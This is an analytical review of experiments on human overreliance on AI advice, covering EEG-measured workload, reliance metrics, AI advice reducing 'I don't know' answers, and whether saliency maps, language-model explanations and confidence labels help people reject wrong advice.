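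Ambiguity is a property of the evidence, while difficulty depends on the person making the decision. A hairline fracture on an X-ray may be hard for a student to spot but obvious to a radiologist, so the image is not ambiguous. An ambiguous image fits two diagnoses about equally well, whoever looks at it. In some tasks, no evidence available at the time could settle the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime, which depends partly on circumstances that neither the decision-maker nor the AI can see.

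Every picture in the EEG experiment has a correct label, because an earlier research team made the pictures by adding noise to ordinary photographs. But heavy noise can remove the details that identify an object. In some difficult decisions, participants probably overlooked something visible, and in others nothing visible would have identified the object. A saliency map can point out an overlooked aircraft, but it can't restore detail the noise destroyed.

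Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt difficult, whereas the task's objective complexity mattered less. In another study they cite, AI errors lowered people's opinion of the AI's accuracy less on ambiguous items than on easy ones. Neither study measured whether people relied on the right advice. Relying more on advice for hard items can be sensible, since people have more to gain from it there. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorted shapes into two categories with and without automated cues, and the cues clearly helped on difficult items.

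### The EEG experiment

Zhang and colleagues recruited 45 volunteers and dropped those with more than ten incomplete responses, which left 34 with an average age of 26. This may have removed some of the people who found the task hardest, since they were probably more likely to miss the six-second limit.

Each participant saw 240 pictures, which the researchers had classified as easy, medium or hard, with 80 at each level. The AI model was right on 91% of its test pictures, but the researchers chose the 240 so that it was right on 64 of the 80 (80%) at each level. Its accuracy therefore did not depend on how hard the pictures were for participants, though in practice pictures that are hard for people may be hard for the AI too. The four answer options were the model's four highest-ranked labels, with the true label swapped in if it was missing.

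Participants had six seconds for each of their two answers, and half of the trials included a Grad-CAM map. All 40 pictures in a set had the same preset difficulty, and the order of the sets varied between participants.

The researchers used k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, to divide each participant's trials into two groups by the root mean square and variance of the workload index. K-means starts with two provisional centres and assigns every trial to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its trials and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It does not use the pictures' preset difficulty. Its groups matched the preset difficulty of easy and hard pictures 79% of the time on average, compared with 72% to 78% for four other algorithms. The researchers left medium pictures out of this comparison because those pictures did not clearly belong to either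 group.

Zhang and colleagues analysed reliance with logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, and allowed for differences between participants. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.80 means odds of 4. An odds ratio of 1 means that a factor doesn't change the odds.

| Outcome | Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
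|---|---|---|---|
| RSR | high vs low workload | 0.101 | 0.026 to 0.210 |
| RAIR | high vs low workload | 0.787 | 0.547 to 1.103 |
| RSR | map vs no map | 1.029 | 0.640 to 1.739 |
| Final accuracy, low workload | map vs no map | 0.945 | 0.719 to 1.242 |
| Final accuracy, high workload | map vs no map | 1.143 | 0.965 to 1.355 |

Only the first result is statistically significant. The odds of resisting wrong advice under high workload were about a tenth of those under low workload. If the researchers coded the two workload levels symmetrically, as the label "contrast" in their appendix suggests, the model's estimated RSR for a typical participant is about 0.97 under low workload and 0.74 under high workload. RAIR was a little over half in both groups.

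Under low workload, participants alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, which was right about 80% of the time. With its advice they reached about 92%, better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Under high workload, they started out much less accurate than the AI and reached only about 71% with its advice, which is worse than the AI alone.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that on difficult pictures, participants became more willing to switch answers but more erratic about when they did so. They argue that participants were not simply trusting the AI blindly, because blind trust would have raised RAIR as well as lowering RSR. Alternatively, wrong first answers may have had different causes in the two groups. A wrong answer on a clear picture may often be a slip, such as pressing the wrong key, which people correct as soon as they see the right answer, while a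 wrong answer on a noisy picture is more likely to be a guess. Similar RAIR scores could then come from quick corrections in the clear-picture group and a general willingness to defer in the noisy-picture group.

### What the EEG added

Because the workload measure came from the first viewing, it can't show whether participants understood the maps. They may have been too overloaded to take the maps in, or they may have understood them but found them useless for spotting errors, since a map can highlight a sensible region even when the label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues had thought that maps might raise RAIR by helping people notice objects they had overlooked. They suggest that pictures with such objects were too rare for this effect to show.

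It is also unclear whether the experiment needed EEG. The preset difficulty of a picture or the participant's confidence might have predicted reliance just as well. The researchers had a confidence rating for every first answer but did not use it. They might also have used the time a participant took to choose the first answer, without extra equipment.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the 21% mismatch between workload and preset difficulty as a sign that difficulty is subjective. Some people do recognise pictures that others can't, but an inaccurate measure would also produce mismatches. If agreement with the preset levels counts as evidence that the measure works, and disagreement as evidence that it captures something personal, hardly any result could count against it. A better test would compare RSR between the low-workload and high-workload EEG groups using only the preset hard pictures.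 If the EEG captures something about the person that the preset level misses, RSR should still differ.

A related problem is that participants saw 40 pictures of the same difficulty in a row, so they could concentrate during a hard set and relax during an easy one. The EEG may have partly reflected this general state rather than the difficulty of each picture. Showing the pictures in random order would have avoided this. AI4Europe's catalogue describes the EEG dataset as a way to infer how difficult each decision was for each participant. If the dataset also includes the answers and confidence ratings, other researchers could run several of these checks without making new recordings.

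According to the preprint, the reliance analysis included medium pictures, which would make 33 × 240 = 7,920 decisions for the 33 people in the regressions. The accuracy models contain only 5,143. Without the medium pictures there would be at most 33 × 160 = 5,280 decisions, which is close to 5,143 once missed answers are subtracted, so the researchers probably left the medium pictures out. If so, the odds ratio of 0.101 compares the two extremes of difficulty and provides little evidence about decisions in between.

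The experiment could not rule out a useful effect of explanations. Only 48 of the 240 pictures came with wrong advice, and many of those did not count towards RSR. The RSR model contains 699 decisions, or about 21 per person. Each person therefore made only about five decisions in each of the four combinations of workload level and maps (with or without), so the confidence interval is wide. If RSR without maps is 0.80, the interval for RSR with maps runs from 0.72 to 0.87. Under high workload, the interval for final accuracy runs from a loss of one percentage point to a gain of about six, and a gain that large would matter a great deal in medicine.

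The preprint also appears to contain a copying error. It gives the same odds ratio, interval and test statistics for the effect of explanations on RSR and on RAIR. The appendix lists coefficients of 0.03 for RSR and −0.01 for RAIR, which correspond to odds ratios of 1.03 and 0.99, so the figures in the text seem to belong to RSR. The conclusion would be the same either way, and the abstract of Zhang and colleagues' journal version also reports no significant effect of explanations. Anyone citing an exact figure for RAIR should check the full journal article.

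### A changed formula for RSR

Schemmer and colleagues defined RSR for decisions with two options. With four options, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a picture shows a boat, the participant says "car" and the AI says "chair". Zhang and colleagues count a switch from "car" to "chair" as overreliance. If the participant stays with "car", the researchers leave the case out, because the participant was wrong to trust their own answer but the AI's would have been no better. Their formula is

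RSR = right answers kept ÷ (right answers kept + all switches to wrong advice).

Switching from one wrong answer to another lowers RSR, but staying with a wrong answer never raises it. RSR therefore falls when people make more first errors, even if they switch to wrong advice at a constant rate, such as 20%, whatever their first answer was.

| | Easy pictures | Hard pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 90 | 40 |
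| Wrong first answers that differ from the AI's | 5 | 40 |
| Right answers kept | 72 | 32 |
| Switches from right to wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Switches from wrong to wrong | 1 | 8 |
| RSR, original formula | 72/90 = 0.80 | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| RSR, changed formula | 72/91 = 0.79 | 32/48 = 0.67 |

This alone is unlikely to have produced the whole effect. The odds fall from 72/19 to 32/16, an odds ratio of 0.53, far from the reported 0.101. Even blind guessing would not produce an effect that large. A guess among four options that differs from the AI's wrong answer is right a third of the time. If all first answers on hard pictures were guesses of this kind and the switching rate stayed constant, the odds ratio would be about 0.35, which is still above 0.210, the upper end of the confidence interval.

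However, people probably give up a guess more readily than an answer they are sure of, and if so, the added cases matter much more. Suppose people abandon a right answer in only 2 of 90 cases on easy pictures and 1 of 40 on hard ones. They also switch from one wrong answer to another once on the easy pictures and 13 times on the hard ones. RSR then drops from 88/91 (0.97) to 39/53 (0.74), about the drop that the regression implies. Thirteen switches in 40 cases is not an unusually high rate, since participants with a wrong first answer accepted right advice about half the time.

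The experiment therefore shows that participants adopted wrong advice more often on difficult pictures, relative to the right answers they kept, but not that they gave up right answers more often. Some of the switches may have been from one wrong answer to another. The difference would matter in a hospital, because a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis on an AI's advice ends up with a worse one, while a doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another may be no worse off. Reporting the two kinds of switch separately would show which was more common.

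### Overreliance by outcome and by policy

Overreliance is usually defined as accepting wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* calls this outcome-graded reliance and points out that nobody can apply it until they know the right answer, and that it can give opposite verdicts on identical decisions. Suppose two loan applications contain the same information and the AI recommends approving both. If the bank follows the advice and only one borrower repays, the definition counts the other approval as overreliance, although the bank could not have told the applications apart. The alternative, which the paper calls strategy-graded reliance, is to judge people's policy for when to follow advice. By this standard, they should follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would.

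The two standards lead to different conclusions about the difficult pictures. The following numbers are invented but roughly match the accuracy and RAIR that Zhang and colleagues found under high workload.

| AI advice | First answer | Pictures | Right at the end | Right if always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| right | wrong | 32 | 17 | 32 |
| wrong | right | 8 | 7 | 0 |
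| wrong | wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 72 | 80 |

This participant lost one right answer by accepting wrong advice and missed 15 by rejecting right advice. Always following the AI would have given 80 right answers instead of 72. Overall, the participant relied on the AI too little, even though some individual decisions count as overreliance. Warning participants to be more sceptical of the AI on difficult pictures might have raised RSR and lowered accuracy.

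Guo and colleagues describe a contradiction in the literature. When a person with an AI performs better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person has apparently relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who examine individual errors in these experiments often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, so they call the problem overreliance.

Whether participants should have known to follow the AI depends on what information they had. The procedure Zhang and colleagues describe includes no feedback on whether an answer was right. Participants could judge the AI on pictures they recognised easily, where it was wrong one time in five, but they had no direct way to learn that it did equally well on pictures they could not make out. Someone who assumed that the AI also struggled with heavy noise had a sensible reason to hesitate. *In Search of Verifiability*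 notes that people can base their expectations on the AI's past accuracy, on features of the case at hand or on the advice itself. For example, a photographer who knows that snow misleads a camera's automatic exposure may override it only in snow.

Which AI answers people accept can matter more than how often they accept them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. Participants therefore needed a way to recognise wrong answers more than a general warning to trust the AI less.

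On difficult pictures, such recognition may be impossible, and an RSR of 0.74 would then reflect a lack of information and not poor judgement.

### Workload from competing tasks

Difficult pictures differ from easy ones in more than workload, so Zhang and colleagues could not show that workload itself led people to accept wrong advice. Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) varied workload directly in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*. Thirty people handled several tasks at once in simulated drone missions, and an AI system with explanations supported one of the tasks. The researchers set the overall workload to low, medium or high and told participants to give the AI-supported task either low or high priority.

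Higher workload made participants rely more on the AI, especially when the task it supported had low priority. They also checked fewer of its alerts, although many were false. Alami and colleagues consider the extra reliance proper offloading (leaving mental work to a tool) but the decline in checking a risk. How much participants used the explanations depended on the task's priority, and workload had no significant effect on this.

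In this experiment, people could have checked the alerts but were busy with another task. With the noisy pictures, they had six seconds and no other task, but the images often gave them little to check. The remedies would differ. Fewer simultaneous tasks or quicker checks might help an overloaded operator, but would do little for someone looking at an image that even an unhurried expert could not identify.

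### Brain activity when people give up

A harder task does not always produce more brain activity, because people may stop trying. Molina-Perez, Cortes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligent Tools on Decision Making*, recorded EEG from 54 people during a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists use to study decisions. Players repeatedly choose from four decks and learn from experience which ones pay best. The decks produced only wins in the simple version, but in the complex version they also produced losses of up to 400 points in 40% to 50% of rounds. Each participant played 100 rounds of both versions with and without an "AI tool".

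The tool was simulated and used truthful information. It showed each deck's average wins and losses and suggested what to do next. At first it told participants to try every deck at least three times. Then it advised them to drop the two worse decks. Once they had tried each of the better decks ten times, it recommended the best one.

In the simple game, participants did equally well with and without the tool. In the complex game, they did not improve over 100 rounds without the tool. With it, they improved for about 25 to 30 rounds and then levelled off, still below their scores in the simple game. The tool helped some participants a great deal, while others did no better than without it.

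EEG activity fell across most of the scalp in the complex game without the tool and rose when the tool was available, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They think participants without the tool gave up. The scores support this, as do the response times, which kept getting shorter although the choices did not improve. In interviews, several participants said they could not find a better deck, and some thought their choices did not matter.

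But the EEG results only weakly support this explanation. The tool added numbers and a suggestion to the screen, so participants had more to read, and their eye movements and visual processing probably changed. Part of the increase in theta power was over the occipital region at the back of the head, where the brain processes visual information. The interpretation of the alpha rhythm is also questionable. Molina-Perez and colleagues interpret the fall in alpha power without the tool as lower cognitive load, but in the workload index a fall in alpha indicates higher workload. Theta power fell as well, so the index could have moved in either direction. The working paper also reports 54 participants in the abstract and methods but 27 in the results, without explaining the difference.

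The tool did not give misleading advice, so the experiment can't measure overreliance, but it does show people underusing good advice. Participants could have found the best deck in fewer than 25 rounds by following the tool's suggestions. Almost nobody relied on the suggestions alone, and many told the interviewers that they had ignored the tool because they believed it was wrong.

If Zhang and colleagues' participants also gave up on some hard pictures, those trials may have been classified as low-workload based on the EEG. This can't have happened often, because first answers in the low-workload group were about as accurate as the AI's. But even a modest number of such trials would make the comparison between workload groups less clear.

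### Giving up "I don't know"

Participants in the picture experiment had to choose an answer even when they had no idea, whereas people outside the laboratory can often decline to answer. One guess in four was right by luck, and switching from a lucky guess to wrong advice counted as overreliance even though the participant had not known the answer.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice changes how often people say they don't know an answer. Across five online experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could type an answer, leave the question blank or write that they did not know. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, and the language model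 they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could ask the model declined 6% of the time. The live model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Participants chose whether to ask the AI in experiments 2 and 3, while its answer appeared automatically in experiment 4.

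| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without money at stake, people with AI answered more questions but were right only 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% without AI. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the AI must have displaced about two thirds of the right answers that people would have given on their own, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Participants did not give a first answer before seeing the advice, so RSR cannot be calculated for individuals. The loss is still much larger than among the dermatologists described earlier, who answered before seeing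 the advice and gave up 14% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. The tasks and participants were too different to attribute the whole gap to whether people answered first.

Having money at stake made people more careful. In experiment 3, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and more of their answers were right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on declining, but none of the three experiments showed this effect significantly. People declined somewhat more often for money both with and without AI, most clearly in experiment 3, and those with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

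The advice cost people money in experiment 4. With AI and money at stake, people were right 14% of the time, declined to answer 7% of the time and were wrong 79% of the time, which works out to an average loss of about 6.5 cents per question. People without AI were right 27% of the time and wrong 34% of the time, for an average loss of less than one cent. Given the payments, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%.

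Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI's advice was almost always wrong. That follows only if delegation is judged by its outcome, since participants did not know how bad the advice was. When the researchers put the same questions to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so people used to such systems had some reason to expect a right answer. And when no money was at stake, a wrong answer was penalized no more than declining, so giving the AI's answer was reasonable even for someone who doubted it. The conditions with money are therefore better evidence of overreliance, and the AI made participants less likely to decline in those too. How much AI advice would reduce "I don't know" answers if it were usually right remains untested.

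In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale with access to the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But participants rated their confidence in the answer they had just given, which was often the AI's. A high rating could mean that they had lost track of what they did not know, or that they knew they had no idea and trusted the AI. To tell these apart, researchers could ask people to rate their own knowledge before the advice appears and their trust in the advice afterwards.

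## Whether explanations reduce overreliance

For an explanation to prevent overreliance, four things have to be true when the AI advice is wrong:

1. People read the explanation or look at it.
2. They understand it.
3. They can tell from it that the advice is wrong.
4. They act on this and reject the advice.

For an explanation to prevent overreliance, a person must read it, understand it, use it to tell good advice from bad, and act on that judgment. If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the explanation would lead people to reject only 41% of wrong advice. Reading, understanding and acting depend mostly on the person, but telling good advice from bad also depends on the explanation. If the explanation looks equally convincing in both cases, even a careful reader can't use it to tell them apart.

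*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles on classification tasks. On average, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people without help, but only slightly better than people given advice alone, in a comparison with 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag measured task performance, not overreliance, and explanations may work well in some tasks and do harm in others even though the average effect is small.

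### Checking a route through a maze

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people choose, not necessarily consciously, whether checking the AI's advice is worth the effort. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, and tends to pick whichever offers the most benefit for the effort. Earlier researchers had instead suggested that explanations fail to reduce overreliance because they raise trust, or because people fix on the first answer they see.

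Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this comparison in words, but a simple version is easy to write in symbols. Let b be what a right answer is worth to the person and p the probability that the AI is right. Let s be the cost of solving the task and c the cost of checking the advice, and suppose that both always lead to the right answer. Then:

- accepting the advice is worth p × b
- solving the task is worth b − s
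- checking the advice is worth b − c

Solving the task (effort s) or checking the advice (effort c) is worthwhile only if the effort is below (1 − p) × b. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance when solving the task takes more effort than this threshold and the explanation brings the effort of checking below it. In the invented example below, b is 10 and p is 0.8, so the threshold is 2.

| Maze | Explanation | Cost of solving | Cost of checking | Best choice |
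|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | none | 1 | 1 | solve or check |
| easy | drawn route | 1 | 1 | solve or check |
| hard | none | 6 | 6 | accept |
| hard | written directions | 6 | 5 | accept |
| hard | drawn route | 6 | 1 | check |

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five online studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a line showing the AI's route. When the advice was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. The studies therefore tested whether people would make the effort to check.

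In the first study, 340 people solved mazes on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The drawn route made no clear difference in easy mazes but reduced overreliance in hard ones. The published estimates seem to be differences in log odds, because one interval reaches above 150 and a difference between percentages cannot exceed 100. If so, the odds of accepting wrong advice in hard mazes were nearly six times as high without the route (95% interval 2.4 to 15.8). For medium mazes the ratio was about 2.5 (0.7 to 8), so it is unclear whether the route helped there. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, counts the medium mazes as a success in a figure caption, but the interval does not support this.

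In the second study, the researchers replaced the drawn route with written directions such as "left, up, right". People given written directions accepted wrong advice more often than people shown the drawn route, and about as often as people given no explanation. Presumably many did not work through the directions. However, the researchers recruited the written-directions group separately and compared it with the drawn-route group from the first study, so people were not randomly assigned between the two groups.

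The third study made errors obvious by colouring the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted wrong advice. Each probably saw only three wrong answers. If so, none of 45 wrong answers were accepted, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 7%.

In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the threshold (1 − p) × b rises from 0.2 cents to 10 cents. People overrelied less when the bonus was larger. This is the best evidence that overreliance is partly a choice, because the bonus didn't change the mazes or how easy the explanation was to understand.

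The last study measured what explanations were worth to 76 people. They chose repeatedly between a maze worth 100 credits with only the AI's answer and a maze worth fewer credits with an explanation, and the researchers adjusted the lower amount after each choice. (The published formula is probably misprinted, because it would raise that amount after a second choice of the explanation, which contradicts the description.) Participants gave up 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up 19 more credits for a drawn route than for written directions, a difference worth less than 2 cents.

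### Highlighted words in biographies

Most explanations don't show steps that people can check. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested highlighted words, the closest text equivalent of a saliency map, in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Two hundred people read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A model's answer appeared above the text. For 97 participants, a method called LIME also highlighted the words that counted most for and against that answer. LIME makes small changes to the input, such as deleting words, and estimates each word's influence from how the output changes.

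The researchers selected 14 biographies that the model got wrong. Each participant classified nine of them without help and the other five with advice, mixed in with 14 biographies on which the model was right. The unaided answers provided a measure of difficulty:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the share expected from guessing among five professions. The easiest biography scored 0.1, with 92% of people agreeing on an answer, and the hardest scored 0.66, with 47% agreeing. A text would count as easy even if nearly everyone chose the same wrong answer, because people have no trouble choosing.

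People agreed with wrong advice more often as biographies became harder, and the increase was steeper for those given explanations (p = .039). Compared with people without explanations, they accepted less wrong advice on the easiest biographies and slightly more on the hardest. If the reported odds ratios use a difficulty of zero as their baseline, the two groups accepted wrong advice equally often at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of unaided people choose the same answer.

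The evidence for this pattern is thin. The interaction was not significant for accuracy on the same biographies (p = .118). The researchers also sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and measured how much wrong advice changed people's answers compared with having no AI. In no group did this effect differ significantly between people with and without explanations. With only 14 biographies, a few unusual texts could also have affected the result. There is clearer evidence that explanations did not eliminate overreliance, because wrong advice moved people towards the AI's answer at every level of difficulty, with or without highlights.

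Zhang, Buchner and colleagues suggest that people could use the highlights only when they already knew the answer. Someone who is sure that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the word "students" misled the model into answering "professor". Someone unsure whether it describes a surgeon or a professor learns only that "students" suggests a professor, which they probably knew. If so, people read and understood the highlights but couldn't tell from them whether the advice was wrong. The researchers did not test comprehension, so some participants may have ignored or misunderstood the highlights.

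### Effortful and ambiguous decisions

The two experiments may have had different results because their tasks were hard in different ways. Explanations helped with hard mazes, which take effort to solve, but not with hard biographies, which, like the noisy photographs, leave several answers plausible.

| Decision | Explanation | Overreliance with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze: little work, clear answer | route that people can check | no clear change |
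| Hard maze: much work, clear answer | route that people can check | lower |
| Easy biography: little work, clear answer | influential words | probably lower |
| Hard biography: little work, unclear answer | influential words | not lower, perhaps higher |

The cost-benefit account can cover hard biographies if it drops the assumption that checking always leads to the right answer. If checking leads to the right answer with probability q, it is worthwhile only when (q − p) × b is greater than c. When the AI is right 75% of the time (p = 0.75) and a person who checks ends up right 50% of the time (q = 0.5), the left side is negative, so making the highlights easier to read or raising the bonus would not make checking worthwhile.

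The results for easy decisions are harder to reconcile. According to the cost-benefit account, explanations should add little when people can easily work out the answer, yet the highlights seemed to help with easy biographies. One possible reason is that people rarely accepted a wrong exit in an easy maze, so there was little overreliance to reduce, whereas wrong advice misled some readers even when the biography was clear. The maze participants, unlike the biography readers, had also practised with feedback on their answers. A direct test would use one task, vary effort and ambiguity separately, and give some people checkable explanations and others only highlights.

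### Why saliency maps seldom reveal errors

A saliency map has the same weakness as highlighted words, and the way researchers calculate it shows why. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made maps for visual puzzles by sliding a black square of 20 × 20 pixels across each picture in steps of 10 pixels. At each position, they recorded how much the model's score for its own answer changed:

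Δ = |original score − score with the region covered|

Stronger colours on the map mark larger changes. The calculation starts from the model's answer, whether or not it is right. In the earlier example of a dog mistaken for a cat, a map for "dog" could look almost the same as the map for "cat". A viewer who sees the colour on the animal may infer that the answer is right, but the colour's position doesn't show that.

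The maps also lose information in other steps. Because Δ is an absolute value, a region that counted against the answer gets the same colour as one that counted equally for it. Cohen and colleagues also rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1. The most influential region is therefore always brightly coloured, even if covering it hardly changed the score, and a near-guess can produce as vivid a map as a confident answer.

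Maps can expose a model that used the wrong part of a picture, such as one that answered "boat" because of the water when there was no boat. They are more useful for this the more often wrong answers come with odd-looking maps. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and the map looks sensible for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After a sensible map, the probability that the AI is right rises only to 82%. After an odd one, it falls to 67%, so a person with no better idea should still follow the advice. In the maze studies, by contrast, a line through a wall meant the advice was certainly wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to highlighted image patches and words, which give incomplete information about how the model reached its answer.

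Experiments with saliency maps mostly fit this analysis. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, cite a study in which AI advice helped people with a face identification task but saliency maps did not. In the EEG experiment described earlier, the maps had no significant effect on reliance. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers several studies in which heat maps increased trust and reliance in complex visual tasks. If the maps look convincing even when the AI is wrong, some of that extra reliance will be overreliance.

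### Fluent explanations

Large language models can explain their answers in readable prose, but they can argue just as fluently for wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues tested explanations on pattern puzzles in which people choose a grid's missing panel from eight options. In a first study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a specialised network. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence hardly changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation. The students evidently paid some attention to the explanations, since they became more confident, but they did not get better at spotting errors.

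Cohen and colleagues then compared different kinds of help. They gave 100 students ten puzzles each, with or without AI advice that was right on six. Another 80 students answered ten LSAT questions, again with advice that was right on six. Some saw explanations, and others saw the probability the model assigned to each option. "Recovery" in the table means rejecting wrong advice and finding the right answer.

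| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Recovery from wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
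| LSAT | probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people given fluent explanations recovered from 13 of 80 AI errors (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 for people given probabilities. Differences in recovery across the four kinds of AI support narrowly missed significance (p = .055). The explanations came from Claude and the probabilities from the specialised network, so the two groups also saw different wrong answers, and Claude's may have been more tempting. People given explanations may also have accepted less than the remaining 83.8% of the wrong advice, because rejecting it and choosing another wrong panel also counted as not recovering.

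On the LSAT questions, the ranking reversed. Students with explanations from ChatGPT-5 followed more of the AI's correct advice, corrected more of its mistakes and were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. This is probably because readers can check a verbal argument against the wording of the question step by step, whereas for the pattern puzzles they first had to translate the words into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers. Accuracy improved a lot, but the evidence that students corrected more mistakes is less certain, because the paper reports identical test statistics for both results, which suggests a copying error. Even with explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

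Prose explanations have helped in another text-based task. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, found that lay people's final judgements were more often right when the AI's answer came with an explanation.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasive writing increases overreliance. In the experiment, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o. Three groups also saw an explanation that the model had been asked to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it.

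Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .03), and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed decisions but did not significantly increase reliance, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Most participants probably read the explanations, so the most likely problem is that they couldn't tell from them when the AI was wrong. The table couldn't show this for certain either, since two students with the same study habits and family background can get different grades.

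People might learn to recognise bad explanations if they found out after each decision whether the advice had been right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examined this by re-analysing the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. When people received explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

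Only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback, and none of them compared people with and without it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, but their explanations still did not improve accuracy. Twenty decisions may have been too few for participants to learn from, or the explanations may have contained no signs of AI error for them to learn.

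### Stated confidence

A confidence label shows people how likely the advice is to be right, so they don't have to work it out from an explanation. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), textual and visual explanations barely changed how well people matched their reliance to the AI's accuracy, but showing the AI's confidence improved that match significantly. Cau and Spano compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model in loan approval and job screening. In their analysis of accuracy and overreliance, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor in both tasks.

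Such confidence labels help only if they are accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles to solve, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles the labels were well calibrated, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. On seven the labels were reversed, and on the other five the confidence was medium.

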